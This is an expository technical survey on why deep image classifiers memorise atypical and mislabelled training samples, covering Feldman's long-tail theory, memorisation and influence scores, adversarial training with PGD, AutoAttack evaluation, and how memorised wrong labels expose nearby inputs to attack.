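# Memorising atypical samples and adversarial robustness in deep networks

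## Memorisation, atypical samples and adversarial attacks

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a label such as "lobster" or "bus". Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its answers match the labels people have given to a set of example pictures. Modern networks have enough weights to match nearly every label in the training set, including those of atypical samples, which are correctly labelled but look unlike most others of their class. The rest of the data helps little with such a picture, so the network can fit it only by memorising its label.

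Memorising atypical samples improves a network's accuracy on ordinary test pictures, but it does little for its resistance to attack and may harm it. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training*, trained networks to withstand small malicious changes to the input, using CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes. During training, clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered test inputs) on atypical test samples rose to about 40%. Robust accuracy, which counts only the answers that stay correct under an attack of fixed size, stayed near 10% on the same samples throughout. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, left out the 10,000 training pictures with the highest training error from CIFAR-10, a similar set with ten classes. Clean accuracy fell from 87.19%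 to 84.70%, and robust accuracy rose from 51.80% to 53.36%.

Xu and colleagues selected pictures by a memorisation score, while Lee and colleagues selected them by the error each picture accumulates during training. A picture with high error may simply be mislabelled.

### The memorisation score and influence

The usual definition of memorisation comes from the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman, and Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, turned it into something measurable. Take a training algorithm $A$ and a training set $S$ in which picture $x_i$ has label $y_i$. Train many networks $h$ on the full set, train many more on the set without picture $i$, and compare how often the two groups classify that picture correctly:

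$$\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i)=\Pr_{h\leftarrow A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{h\leftarrow A(S\setminus i)}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

The probabilities arise because training is partly random: two runs on the same data start from different weights and end in slightly different networks.

Suppose 98% of the networks trained with a certain picture classify it correctly, compared with 20% of those trained without it. Its memorisation score is 0.98 − 0.20 = 0.78. For a picture that resembles many others in its class, the figures might be 99% and 98%, a score of 0.01, because the networks can learn to classify it from the other pictures. Xu and colleagues classed samples with scores below 0.02 as typical and those with scores above 0.15 as atypical. About 40% of the CIFAR-100 training set scores above 0.15.

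A score near zero can also mean that the network never learned the picture. If only 20% of networks classify it correctly even after training on it, there is little accuracy to subtract from. The score therefore depends on the dataset and training algorithm as well as the picture. Xu and colleagues took their scores from standard training, which uses unaltered inputs, and then examined how a different algorithm handles the same pictures.

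Influence is the same difference measured on a test picture $x'_j$:

$$\mathrm{infl}(A,S,i,j)=\Pr_{h\leftarrow A(S)}[h(x'_j)=y'_j]-\Pr_{h\leftarrow A(S\setminus i)}[h(x'_j)=y'_j]$$

A high influence value means that accuracy on the test picture depends on one particular training picture. In most of the high-influence pairs that Feldman and Zhang found, the two pictures look alike to a human. Such a pair plausibly comes from the same subpopulation, a group of similar examples within a class, such as one breed of dog. The pairs are the main empirical support for Feldman's theory that memorising rare examples raises accuracy. Researchers can also use them to sort test data, which has no memorisation scores. Xu and colleagues counted a test picture as atypical when an atypical training picture had an influence above 0.15 on it.

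### Estimating the score at a bearable cost

Computing the scores directly from the definition would require training a new set of networks for every picture left out. Estimating a score with a standard deviation of 0.1 takes on the order of 100 training runs per picture, or five million for a set of 50,000. Feldman and Zhang avoided this by training each network on a random 70% of the data. Each picture is then in some of the subsets and not in others, so the same networks can be used to score every picture. Of the 4,000 networks they trained for CIFAR-100, about 2,800 were trained on a given picture and 1,200 were not, and the estimate is the difference in accuracy on that picture between the two groups. Their error bound implies a standard deviation of at most about 0.035. For ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, they used only 2,000 networks.

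The estimate refers to a training set 30% smaller than the real one. This matters for images with a near-duplicate, of which CIFAR-100 has many. If only the image itself were left out, its near-duplicate would remain and might be enough for the model to classify the image correctly, so the exact score would be low. In the subsampled version, the near-duplicate is also missing from about 30% of runs, which raises the score.

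Training thousands of networks is still beyond most research groups. Feldman and Zhang tried a faster method, training one full network and then refitting only its last layer on each subset. This cut training time by a factor of 720, but it found only 38 CIFAR-100 pictures with memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 for the full procedure. Most of the memorising had already happened in the earlier layers, which had been trained on all the data.

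Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proposed a related measure, the consistency score, in *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models*. It is the average accuracy on a picture over networks that have not trained on it, with training subsets ranging from 10% to 90% of the data. A picture scores high if networks can predict its label from the other pictures, even when they train on few of them. If a network fits every picture it trains on, the memorisation score is roughly one minus the held-out accuracy, so the two measures rank pictures in nearly opposite order. The consistency score needs no less computation, since Jiang, Zhang and colleagues trained 2,000 networks at each of nine subset sizes.

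The same paper contains the shortcut for estimating the consistency score that later work has relied on. Networks tend to learn a picture early if it agrees with many others, so its record over a single training run gives much of the same information. For each picture, Jiang and colleagues averaged either the network's accuracy or its confidence in the correct label over the epochs (passes through the training data). On CIFAR-10, the confidence version reached a rank correlation of about 0.9 with the consistency score. Distances between raw pixels were close to useless, with correlations of 0.15 or less.

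Cumulative training error is the same record turned upside down: a picture that the network misclassifies in 60 of 100 epochs has an error of 0.6. Lee and colleagues ranked their pictures in this way. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) describes a version that averages the loss, a number that grows as the network gives the correct label less probability:

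$$\mathrm{CSL}(x_i)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell\big(y_i,f(x_i,W_t)\big)$$

Here $W_t$ is the weights after epoch $t$, and $T$ is the number of epochs. Another proxy is curvature, meaning how sharply the loss bends around a picture. *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples* (2023) found that the pictures with the highest curvature were rare or mislabelled. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (2025) points out that the raw values of different proxies are on different scales and cannot be compared directly. A cut-off of 0.15 on the memorisation score has no equivalent in training error, so researchers using a proxy usually take a fixed number or share of the top-ranked pictures.

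### Tail classes, atypical samples, wrong labels and hard examples

Writers on machine learning use "long tail" for several kinds of rarity. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) separates three of them: imbalance between classes, atypical samples within a class, and noise. It illustrates the last two with pictures from the lobster class of CIFAR-100. A typical lobster is easy to make out. In the atypical pictures, a distracting background makes the lobster harder to see, but the label is right. The noisy picture shows a crab mislabelled as a lobster.

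A tail class is one with few training examples, even if those examples all look alike. CIFAR-100 has no tail classes, since each class has 500 training images, yet two fifths of those images count as atypical by Xu and colleagues' threshold. A method that gives more weight to small classes would therefore change nothing on CIFAR-100.

It is harder for a machine to distinguish the cluttered lobster from the mislabelled crab. Neither label can be predicted from the rest of the data, so both pictures can get a high memorisation score. Feldman and Zhang found atypical, highly ambiguous and mislabelled pictures among those with scores near 1. Memorising the cluttered lobster can help the network classify similar lobsters in the test set, but memorising the crab teaches it to call crabs lobsters. A network that interpolates its training data fits every label, including the wrong ones, so it memorises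 both pictures.

Hard examples are a fourth category and, unlike the other three, are defined by a measurement. They have high average loss or error during training, for whatever reason. Li and colleagues group hard and atypical samples together, which is risky. Among the pictures with the lowest consistency scores, Jiang and colleagues found some that looked mislabelled, some that were ambiguous, and some that showed atypical forms, such as a burning forest or a fallen bottle. They also gave random labels to a quarter of CIFAR-10. The quarter of pictures ranked lowest by their two best single-run proxies contained more than 95% of the corrupted ones. Training error is therefore good for detecting wrong labels but poor for isolating atypical samples.

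| Category | What puts a picture in it | Example | Is the label right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail class | Its class has few training pictures | Any picture of a rarely photographed species | Usually |
| Atypical sample | It looks unlike most of its class | Lobster against a cluttered background | Yes |
| Mislabelled sample | Somebody attached the wrong label | Crab labelled as a lobster | No |
| Hard example | Its loss or error stays high during training | Either of the two above, or an ambiguous picture | Sometimes |

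How much the mixing matters depends on the dataset. Xu and colleagues regard CIFAR-100 as having few or no wrong labels. If they are right, most of their high-scoring pictures are atypical rather than mislabelled. In a dataset with more wrong labels, the same threshold would select a larger share of mislabelled pictures.

### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that the network gets it wrong. The change is often too small for a person to notice. Researchers fix a perturbation budget, $\epsilon$, the largest change the attacker may make. The usual budget for CIFAR pictures is 8/255. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so the attacker may raise or lower every colour value in the picture by up to 8, about 3% of the range. The permitted pictures form a high-dimensional box around the original.

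Adversarial training is the standard defence. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as one optimisation problem inside another:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

The inner part searches for the change $\delta$, within the budget, that maximises the loss $L$ on picture $x$ with label $y$. The outer part adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce that worst-case loss, averaged over the data. Adversarial training therefore requires the network to give the right answer throughout the box for each picture, rather than at a single point as in standard training. For an atypical sample, this means fitting the memorised label over a whole neighbourhood.

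Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which for one picture goes as follows:

1. Start from a random point inside the box.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction in which changing each colour value would raise the loss.
3. Move every value by a fixed step in that direction, using only the sign of the gradient and ignoring its size.
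4. Put back on the boundary any value that has left the box.
5. Repeat from step 2.

In symbols, with step size $\alpha$ and $\Pi$ for the return to the box:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big)$$

If a colour value is 100 and the budget is 8, the permitted range is 92 to 108. With a random start of 103, a step size of 2 and a gradient that stays positive, the value moves to 105 and then 107. The next step would take it to 109, so the projection returns it to 108. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 for CIFAR-10, then updated the weights on the altered pictures as if they were ordinary training data. Each weight update needs seven extra rounds of gradient computation, so adversarial training takes several times as much computation as standard training.

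PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst point in the box, and the case for it is empirical. Mądry and colleagues started the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures and found many separate maxima with very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

Adversarial training also suffers from robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy late in training keeps rising on the training set but falls on the test set. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the fall began when they reduced the step size of the weight updates, which was also when the network began to fit the hard examples.

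### Why weak attacks overstate robustness

Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a network classifies correctly after an attack. A picture counts as robust if the attack fails, although a better attack might have succeeded, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value. For example, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. The same network scored 56.1% against FGSM, which takes a single gradient step, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% against twenty.

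More steps do not always help. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traces PGD's failures to its fixed step size and its usual loss function, cross-entropy. The fixed step size can leave the attack stuck on a plateau well below the highest loss. The gradient of cross-entropy shrinks towards zero as the network's confidence in the correct label approaches 100%, and computer arithmetic then rounds it to exactly zero, which leaves the attack without a direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant can therefore make it immune to PGD without changing any of its decisions.

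Their remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks that need no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that reduce the step size when progress stalls. One keeps the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss that doesn't change when the outputs are rescaled. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change to the image that changes the network's decision. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes without using gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. One CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 81.30% kept an accuracy of 79.67% under the cross-entropy attack, which looks like near-perfect robustness, but only 40.22% under the full ensemble.

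Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 published networks without random components. Robust accuracy was lower than published for all but one, and more than ten points lower for 13. The worst results came from defences that departed from plain adversarial training, one of which fell from a reported 68.7% to 36.45%. Mądry and colleagues' network lost only three points, from 47.04% to 44.04%, so their conjecture about PGD held up fairly well for the kind of network they had in mind.

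AutoAttack is slow because it spends as much effort on images it will never break as on those it has nearly broken. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) introduces an attack that learns from its early successes which starting directions work against a given network, and begins later attempts there. At each restart it also drops a growing share of the images whose loss remains lowest, and spends the time on the rest. These "hard-to-attack" images are ones the network classifies securely, unlike the hard examples of the training literature. On nearly 50 networks, the method needed about a tenth of AutoAttack's forward passes and measured robust accuracy 0.1 points lower on average.

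The same comparison shows how much the choice of attack matters for claims about memorisation. For most of the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks that Liu and colleagues tested, PGD with 100 steps gave a robust accuracy between half a point and three points higher than AutoAttack. Lee and colleagues gained 1.56 points by removing hard examples. A difference of that size means very little unless the same attack produced both figures, which can't be assumed when they come from different papers.

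## Why memorising rare examples raises accuracy

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives a theoretical explanation for why deep networks memorise labels that the rest of the data contradicts. When rare subpopulations make up enough of the data, an algorithm that doesn't memorise them cannot come close to the best achievable accuracy. Machine learning textbooks have traditionally treated memorisation as a fault, because fitting such labels makes a model more complex, which should not help it on new inputs. Regularisation, which penalises complexity during training, should prevent this, but deep networks commonly reach 95% to 100% accuracy on the training set while test accuracy stays between 50% and 80%. They can fit more than 90% of ImageNet even with completely random labels.

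### Subpopulations of unknown frequency

Feldman treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations. For instance, pictures of birds show many species, in close-up, in foliage or against the sky. Some of these combinations are common and others very rare. The training algorithm has no advance information about how common each subpopulation is, and it may be unable to predict a subpopulation's label without a training example from it.

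In a training set of $n$ pictures, some subpopulations will appear exactly once. Feldman calls the only example from such a subpopulation a singleton. If the subpopulation has a frequency of about $1/n$, roughly one test picture in $n$ will come from it, and fitting the singleton's label is likely to raise accuracy by about $1/n$. But the singleton may be an outlier, from a subpopulation so rare that nothing like it will appear again, in which case fitting its label doesn't raise accuracy.

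When an example appears only once, an algorithm cannot tell whether the example is useful or an outlier. An algorithm that skips all such examples to avoid wasting effort on outliers will also skip the useful ones, so the best policy is to fit them all.

### The cost of leaving singletons unfitted

In the basic version of the model, each subpopulation is a single point with one correct label. Nature draws the frequencies at random from a prior $\pi$ and scales them to add up to one, then draws the labels independently from a distribution $\mathcal F$. For a training algorithm $\mathcal A$ and a training set $S$ of $n$ examples, Feldman proves that

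$$\overline{\mathrm{err}}(\pi,\mathcal F,\mathcal A)\;\ge\;\mathrm{opt}(\pi,\mathcal F)+\tau_1\cdot\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{errn}_S(\mathcal A,1)\big]$$

- $\overline{\mathrm{err}}$ is the algorithm's expected test error, averaged over the possible frequencies, labels and training sets.
- $\mathrm{opt}$ is the lowest expected error that any algorithm could reach in the same situation. It is usually above zero, because some subpopulations never appear in training.
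- $\mathrm{errn}_S(\mathcal A,1)$ is the number of singletons that the trained classifier gets wrong.
- $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation, given that exactly one training example came from it.

The formula for $\tau_1$ follows from Bayes' rule. A subpopulation of frequency $\alpha$ appears exactly once in $n$ draws with probability $n\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$. Averaging $\alpha$ with these probabilities as weights, the factor $n$ cancels:

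$$\tau_1=\frac{\mathbb E_\alpha\big[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]}{\mathbb E_\alpha\big[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]}$$

The rest of the proof adds up the test error, which is the sum over all subpopulations of each one's frequency times the chance of a wrong answer. Since frequencies and labels are independent, a singleton's label carries no information about its frequency, and each singleton that the classifier gets wrong adds $\tau_1$ to the expected error. The full theorem has similar terms for subpopulations that appear twice, three times and so on. None of these terms is negative, so the bound still holds without them.

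Suppose a training set has 50,000 samples, and the data distribution includes 1,000 rare subpopulations, each with a frequency of 1/50,000. Together they make up 2% of the data, and common subpopulations make up the rest. Each rare one appears in training exactly once with probability $(1-1/50{,}000)^{49{,}999}\approx 0.368$, so about 368 of them have a single training example. An algorithm that gets all of these wrong at test time loses $368/50{,}000$, or about 0.74 percentage points of test accuracy. Roughly another 368 never appear in training, so every algorithm has to guess at those, and the resulting error is already included in $\mathrm{opt}$.

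Suppose the same example also includes outliers, with a further 2% of the data coming from 50 million subpopulations, each with a frequency of one in 2.5 billion. These subpopulations supply about 1,000 training pictures, nearly all singletons. The training set now has 1,368 singletons, of which only 368 are useful, and $\tau_1$ falls to about $0.27/n$. Fitting none of the singletons still lowers accuracy by 0.74 points, and fitting a random half lowers it by 0.37. To avoid the whole loss, the algorithm must also memorise about 1,000 labels that will never be useful.

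### Dependence on the frequency distribution

The accuracy gained by memorising rare examples depends on how much of the data comes from subpopulations with frequencies near $1/n$. Feldman's main illustration is a Zipf distribution, in which the $i$-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 samples, about 17% of the samples are singletons, and each one left unfitted adds at least $0.47/n$ to the expected error. In a problem with ten equally common classes, the optimal error is about 15%, and an algorithm that fits the singletons poorly has an error about seven percentage points higher.

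For other distributions, ignoring singletons adds almost no error. Suppose every subpopulation is either common enough to appear dozens of times in training or has a frequency below about $1/(2n^2)$. There may still be many singletons, but nearly all of them are outliers. Feldman shows that ignoring all the singletons then adds at most $1/n$ to the error in total.

The theorem therefore can't support conclusions about a particular dataset until somebody has estimated the frequencies of its subpopulations, and image datasets seldom come with labels for these. Feldman relies on the few that have extra annotation. In the SUN scene dataset, for example, the ways buses and people are visible follow a long-tailed distribution. This makes the long-tail assumption plausible for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but it doesn't establish how heavy their tails are.

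Whether an example is a singleton also depends on the training set. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) offers some support for this. It recomputed memorisation scores on parts of the CIFAR datasets and found that they changed with the number of classes and samples, and with the network's architecture. *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) compared Feldman and Zhang's memorisation scores for CIFAR-100 with a geometric measure of how well the rest of the training set covers each picture. The correlation was negative, so pictures with high memorisation scores tended to be poorly covered. However, poor coverage is equally consistent with a useful atypical sample and a worthless outlier.

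### From single points to real pictures

No two photographs are identical, so fitting a training picture affects test accuracy only if it changes the network's predictions on other pictures. For example, changing a good classifier's predictions on the training pictures alone would ruin its training accuracy but leave its test accuracy almost unchanged.

Feldman's general version of the theorem handles this with an assumption called coupling. Its strength for singletons is a number $\lambda_1$ between 0 and 1. When $\lambda_1=1$, the classifier's prediction on the training picture has the same distribution as its prediction on a random picture from the same subpopulation. Each unfitted singleton now adds $\lambda_1\tau_1$ to the error, so at $\lambda_1=0.5$ the 0.74 points in the worked example shrink to 0.37. The model also assumes that subpopulations do not overlap and that each has one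 label, which leaves out ambiguous pictures.

Coupling means that a model's answer on one training example carries over to similar examples. This is easy to justify for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the label of the most similar training example. Feldman also proves it for certain linear classifiers when the data have many dimensions and the subpopulations are nearly independent. The argument for deep networks is only an analogy, based on the last hidden layer having some of the properties of both kinds of classifier, so experiments are needed to test whether coupling holds for rare pictures.

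The theorem still holds when some labels are wrong, provided that a singleton's observed label is more likely to be right than any other label by a margin $\kappa$. The extra error from not fitting singletons is then multiplied by $\kappa$. Fitting a singleton whose label is probably right therefore improves expected accuracy, although some of the labels fitted this way will be wrong. Memorising a wrong label for a picture from a well-represented subpopulation, however, can only do harm. If the crab labelled as a lobster looks like hundreds of correctly labelled crabs, those pictures already show what its label should be. Li and colleagues object that the theory treats noise as a subset of atypicality and needs a low noise rate. This objection matters most for datasets in which wrong labels are common among ordinary pictures.

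The theorem counts every singleton the classifier gets wrong, whatever the reason, so it also applies to adversarial training, which leaves some rare samples unfitted. It bounds only clean error and does not guarantee that fitting a singleton helps under attack.

### How much of an example the model must keep

Feldman's result concerns labels. In *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) asked how much of the example itself a model must retain.

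In one of their problems, each example is a string of $d$ zeros and ones. Every subpopulation fixes the values at a small set of positions, coin flips fill the rest, and the label is the name of the subpopulation. An algorithm that sees many examples from one subpopulation can compare them and keep only the positions on which they agree. If it sees only one, it can't tell the fixed positions from the coin flips, so it has to keep most of the string, including the noise, to recognise the next example from that subpopulation.

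Their main theorem says that any algorithm close enough to optimal accuracy on such problems satisfies

$$I(X;M\mid P)=\Omega(nd)$$

where $X$ is the training set, $M$ the trained model and $P$ the true distribution of the data. The left side is the information that someone who already knew $P$ would gain about this particular training set by inspecting the model. The right side means at least a constant fraction of $nd$, the size of the whole training set in bits. A near-optimal model therefore contains a good part of its training data, including details that have no bearing on the task. This holds for every training algorithm and every type of model.

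The simplest case has $n$ equally common subpopulations and $n$ examples. About 37% of the examples are singletons, each with $\tau_1=1/n$, by the same arithmetic as in the worked example, applied to the entire dataset. Brown and colleagues also trained logistic regression models and small neural networks on artificial data of this kind. They recovered on average more than 97% of the bits of the singletons by querying the trained models.

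The proofs assume that subpopulations are independent of one another, which Brown and colleagues call a significant simplification for images and language. Li and colleagues doubt that the result applies to ordinary datasets, where subgroups often have more than one example. The need to memorise weakens as data accumulate. With twice as many examples as subpopulations, a constant fraction of subpopulations still have only one example, but once the number of examples is on the order of $N\log N$ for $N$ subpopulations, almost certainly none do. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) similarly finds that memorisation is necessary in high-dimensional problems with a single relevant example, and that the need shrinks as more arrive. The case for memorisation therefore applies mainly to the tail of a dataset.

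### What memorised pictures contribute

Feldman and Zhang tested the theory with their subsampled scores for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They also trained 4,000 networks on MNIST, whose handwritten digits vary little within each class. About 32% of ImageNet's training images had memorisation scores of at least 0.3, and about 36% of CIFAR-100's had scores above 0.25. Memorisation mattered much less on MNIST, as the theory predicts for data with few subpopulations and thousands of examples per class.

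They then removed the memorised pictures and trained again. Because a smaller training set lowers accuracy by itself, they compared the result with removing the same number of pictures at random. On ImageNet, removing the 32% of pictures with scores of at least 0.3 lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, against 2.6 for random removal, probably because most randomly chosen pictures are easy and removing them does less harm. The 0.8-point difference is modest, but it probably understates the value of the atypical samples, since the memorised group also contains mislabelled pictures whose removal should raise accuracy.

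If memorising a singleton helps its own subpopulation, as the theory predicts, accuracy on some test pictures should depend on a single training picture. Feldman and Zhang searched for pairs of training and test pictures from the same class in which the training picture had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test picture.

| Dataset | Matched pairs | Test pictures in the pairs | Share of the test set | Test pictures that depend on a single training picture |
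|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

Next they trained 100 new networks with the training pictures from the CIFAR-100 pairs and 100 without them. Removing those pictures lowered average test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 matched test pictures, accuracy fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 percentage points lost. The training pictures therefore improved accuracy almost entirely on a small set of similar test pictures. Coupling within rare subpopulations would produce this pattern, which is the best evidence for the theory.

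There are far fewer pairs than memorised pictures. CIFAR-100 has about 1,000 pairs, compared with about 18,000 training pictures above the same memorisation threshold. The size of the test set explains part of the gap, because a subpopulation with a frequency of 1/50,000 has only about an 18% chance of appearing among 10,000 test pictures. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) adds that some memorised examples are noise and others are too rare to have a counterpart in the test set.

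The CIFAR-100 pairs contain at most 1,015 training pictures, so removing them lowered accuracy by at least $1.25/n$ per picture on average, the order of magnitude that the theory gives for a useful singleton. Those pictures had been chosen for their effect on the test set, so the typical memorised picture contributes less. On ImageNet, where every picture above a threshold was removed, accuracy fell by about $0.11/n$ per picture, roughly a quarter of the $0.47/n$ in Feldman's Zipf example. Mislabelled pictures, weak coupling or a thinner tail than Zipf's could each explain the shortfall, and the experiment does not distinguish between them.

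### Near-duplicates

Some of the benefit comes from how people assembled the datasets. Feldman and Zhang found that pairs of training and test images with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. Memorising a training image helps greatly when the test set contains nearly the same image, but a classifier in use would seldom encounter such a close match.

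More than 80% of the influences found were below 0.4, and in most of those pairs the two pictures do not come from the same set of photographs. Near-duplicates are therefore a minority of the pairs, but they account for a disproportionate share of the 2.54-point effect because their influence is so high. The effect remains without them, but it is smaller.

The choice of network matters less, since different architectures gave similar sets of memorised pictures as long as their accuracy was similar. When Feldman and Zhang repeated the search on CIFAR-100 with two separate batches of 2,000 networks, about 82% of the pairs in each batch also appeared in the other.

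Other researchers have since extended the tests beyond supervised image classification. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory on language tasks, and Li and colleagues count it as confirmation. *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* (2024) again compared removing memorised examples with removing random ones, this time for image encoders, networks that learn to represent pictures without labels. The CIFAR-10 pictures that these encoders memorised most overlapped heavily with those that Feldman's score ranks highest. The encoders could not have memorised wrong labels, since they received none, so the overlap suggests that many of the top-ranked pictures are unusual in themselves. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that the benefit may go beyond what Feldman's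 model allows, because a network can combine features from memorised rare examples.

### Suppressing memorisation without removing data

Removal experiments are imperfect tests of memorisation because removing a picture takes away both its memorised label and anything more general the network might have learned from it. A cleaner test would keep all the data and prevent the network from memorising.

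A 2017 study by Devansh Arpit and colleagues seemed to contradict Feldman. They used regularisation to reduce networks' ability to fit random labels, found little loss of accuracy on real labels, and concluded that learning does not need memorisation. Feldman replied that nearly all those networks still fitted their real training labels almost perfectly while scoring at most 78% on test data, so they must have memorised many of the real labels. Random labels are also harder to fit than real ones. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) trained networks of varying width on fractions of CIFAR-10, from a sixteenth to the whole set, and found that the capacity to memorise depended most strongly on dataset size when the labels or the pixels were random. A network can fit a fully random dataset poorly and still have ample capacity to memorise the rare examples in a real one.

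Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) suppressed memorisation more directly in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*. They gave every training picture a fixed random label as well as its real one, and attached an extra layer to predict the random label from the network's internal features. The layer can do this only if those features identify individual pictures. By the end of ordinary training on ImageNet, it predicted the random label correctly about 70% of the time. They then added a penalty that pushes the rest of the network towards features that cannot be used to predict the random labels.

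On ImageNet the penalty raised test accuracy by 1.5 points, to 68.5%, while training accuracy fell. On CIFAR-100 even a weak penalty lowered test accuracy. A second type of network gave the same result, which points to the dataset rather than the architecture as the cause. Becker and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on how thoroughly the training set samples each class. When a class has plenty of examples, blocking memorisation forces the network to find features that the class really shares. When it has too few, the shared features may be accidents of the sample, and resemblance to a memorised example is a better guide to the class.

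They tested this by training on smaller fractions of ImageNet. The penalty gave no gain there, although networks memorised more on the smaller sets and the textbook view therefore implies a larger gain. The penalty helped substantially when they added wrong labels to the training set, as expected under both the textbook view and Feldman's.

The ImageNet gain challenges any claim that more memorisation is always better. It is weaker evidence that a network can do without memorisation, because penalising the last layer moved some of the memorisation to layers 2 to 6, where random labels became easier to predict. When Becker and colleagues penalised all 12 layers, memorisation fell throughout the network and the improvement in test accuracy disappeared. Their measure also differs from the memorisation score, since features can identify a picture whose label the network would have predicted without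 training on it.

### Rare subpopulations and rare classes

Higher accuracy on rare subpopulations does not necessarily mean higher accuracy on rare classes. CIFAR-100 has no tail classes, yet networks memorise thousands of its pictures. A tail class may also consist of 30 pictures that all look alike. The network can predict the label of each one from the other 29, so it doesn't need to memorise any of them, and the class gains nothing from the mechanism Feldman describes.

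Feldman's calculations show why limiting memorisation lowers accuracy. Feldman compares groups in a ten-class problem with Zipf frequencies, for an algorithm whose memorisation scores cannot exceed 0.5.

| Subpopulations in the group | Training examples | Accuracy lost by limiting memorisation |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50,000 | about 1.5 points |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | about 3.5 points |
| 25,000 | 50,000 | about 3.1 points |

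Cutting the number of examples to a fifth more than doubles the loss, and so does spreading all 50,000 examples over five times as many subpopulations. A large but varied group can therefore depend on memorisation almost as much as a small one, and the number of examples per subpopulation is a better guide to this dependence than the size of the group.

Becker and colleagues applied their penalty to ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet in which many classes have few training pictures. With memorisation suppressed, the network could no longer classify those classes correctly. When a class has only a few varied pictures, most of them are likely to be the only example of their subpopulation, so a rare class is nearly equivalent to a set of rare subpopulations.

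## How a memorised wrong label exposes nearby inputs to attack

Memorising a wrong label usually does little harm to clean accuracy, because it changes the network's output on one training picture and perhaps a few near-copies. But it can make many more pictures vulnerable to attack. Suppose a network has fitted the crab labelled as a lobster, and hundreds of correctly labelled crabs lie close to that picture. The network may classify all of them correctly, but an attacker can shift any crab within the perturbation budget of the mislabelled picture to match it, and the network will then output "lobster".

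In a one-dimensional example, inputs are spread evenly over a line of length 1 and all belong to one class. A classifier that is wrong only at a single mislabelled training point has zero clean error, because one point has no length. An attacker with a budget of 0.05 can move any input within 0.05 of that point onto it, so the adversarial error (one minus the robust accuracy) is 10%. Ten such points, evenly spaced, expose the whole line while the clean error stays at zero.

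### Wrong labels in dense regions

Theorists call it benign overfitting when a model interpolates noisy training data and still does well on new inputs. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, proved that such a model can be far from benign under attack. Their theorem concerns data that gather in a limited number of small regions. Let $k$ balls, each of radius $\epsilon/2$, together hold at least a share $c_1$ of the data. Each ball must hold at least $c_2/k$ by itself, where $c_2\le c_1$, and all the data in a ball must belong to one class. Now flip each training label independently with probability $\eta$. If the number of training samples satisfies

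$$n\ge\frac{k}{\eta c_2}\ln\frac{k}{\delta}$$

then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier that interpolates the training set has an adversarial error of at least $c_1$ under the budget $\epsilon$.

A training sample lands in a given ball and has its label flipped with probability at least $\eta c_2/k$. The probability that none of the $n$ samples does so is at most $e^{-\eta c_2 n/k}$, which is at most $\delta/k$ by the condition on $n$. Summing over the $k$ balls shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every ball contains a wrong label. Any two points in a ball of radius $\epsilon/2$ are at most $\epsilon$ apart, so fitting one wrong label exposes every point in the ball to attack.

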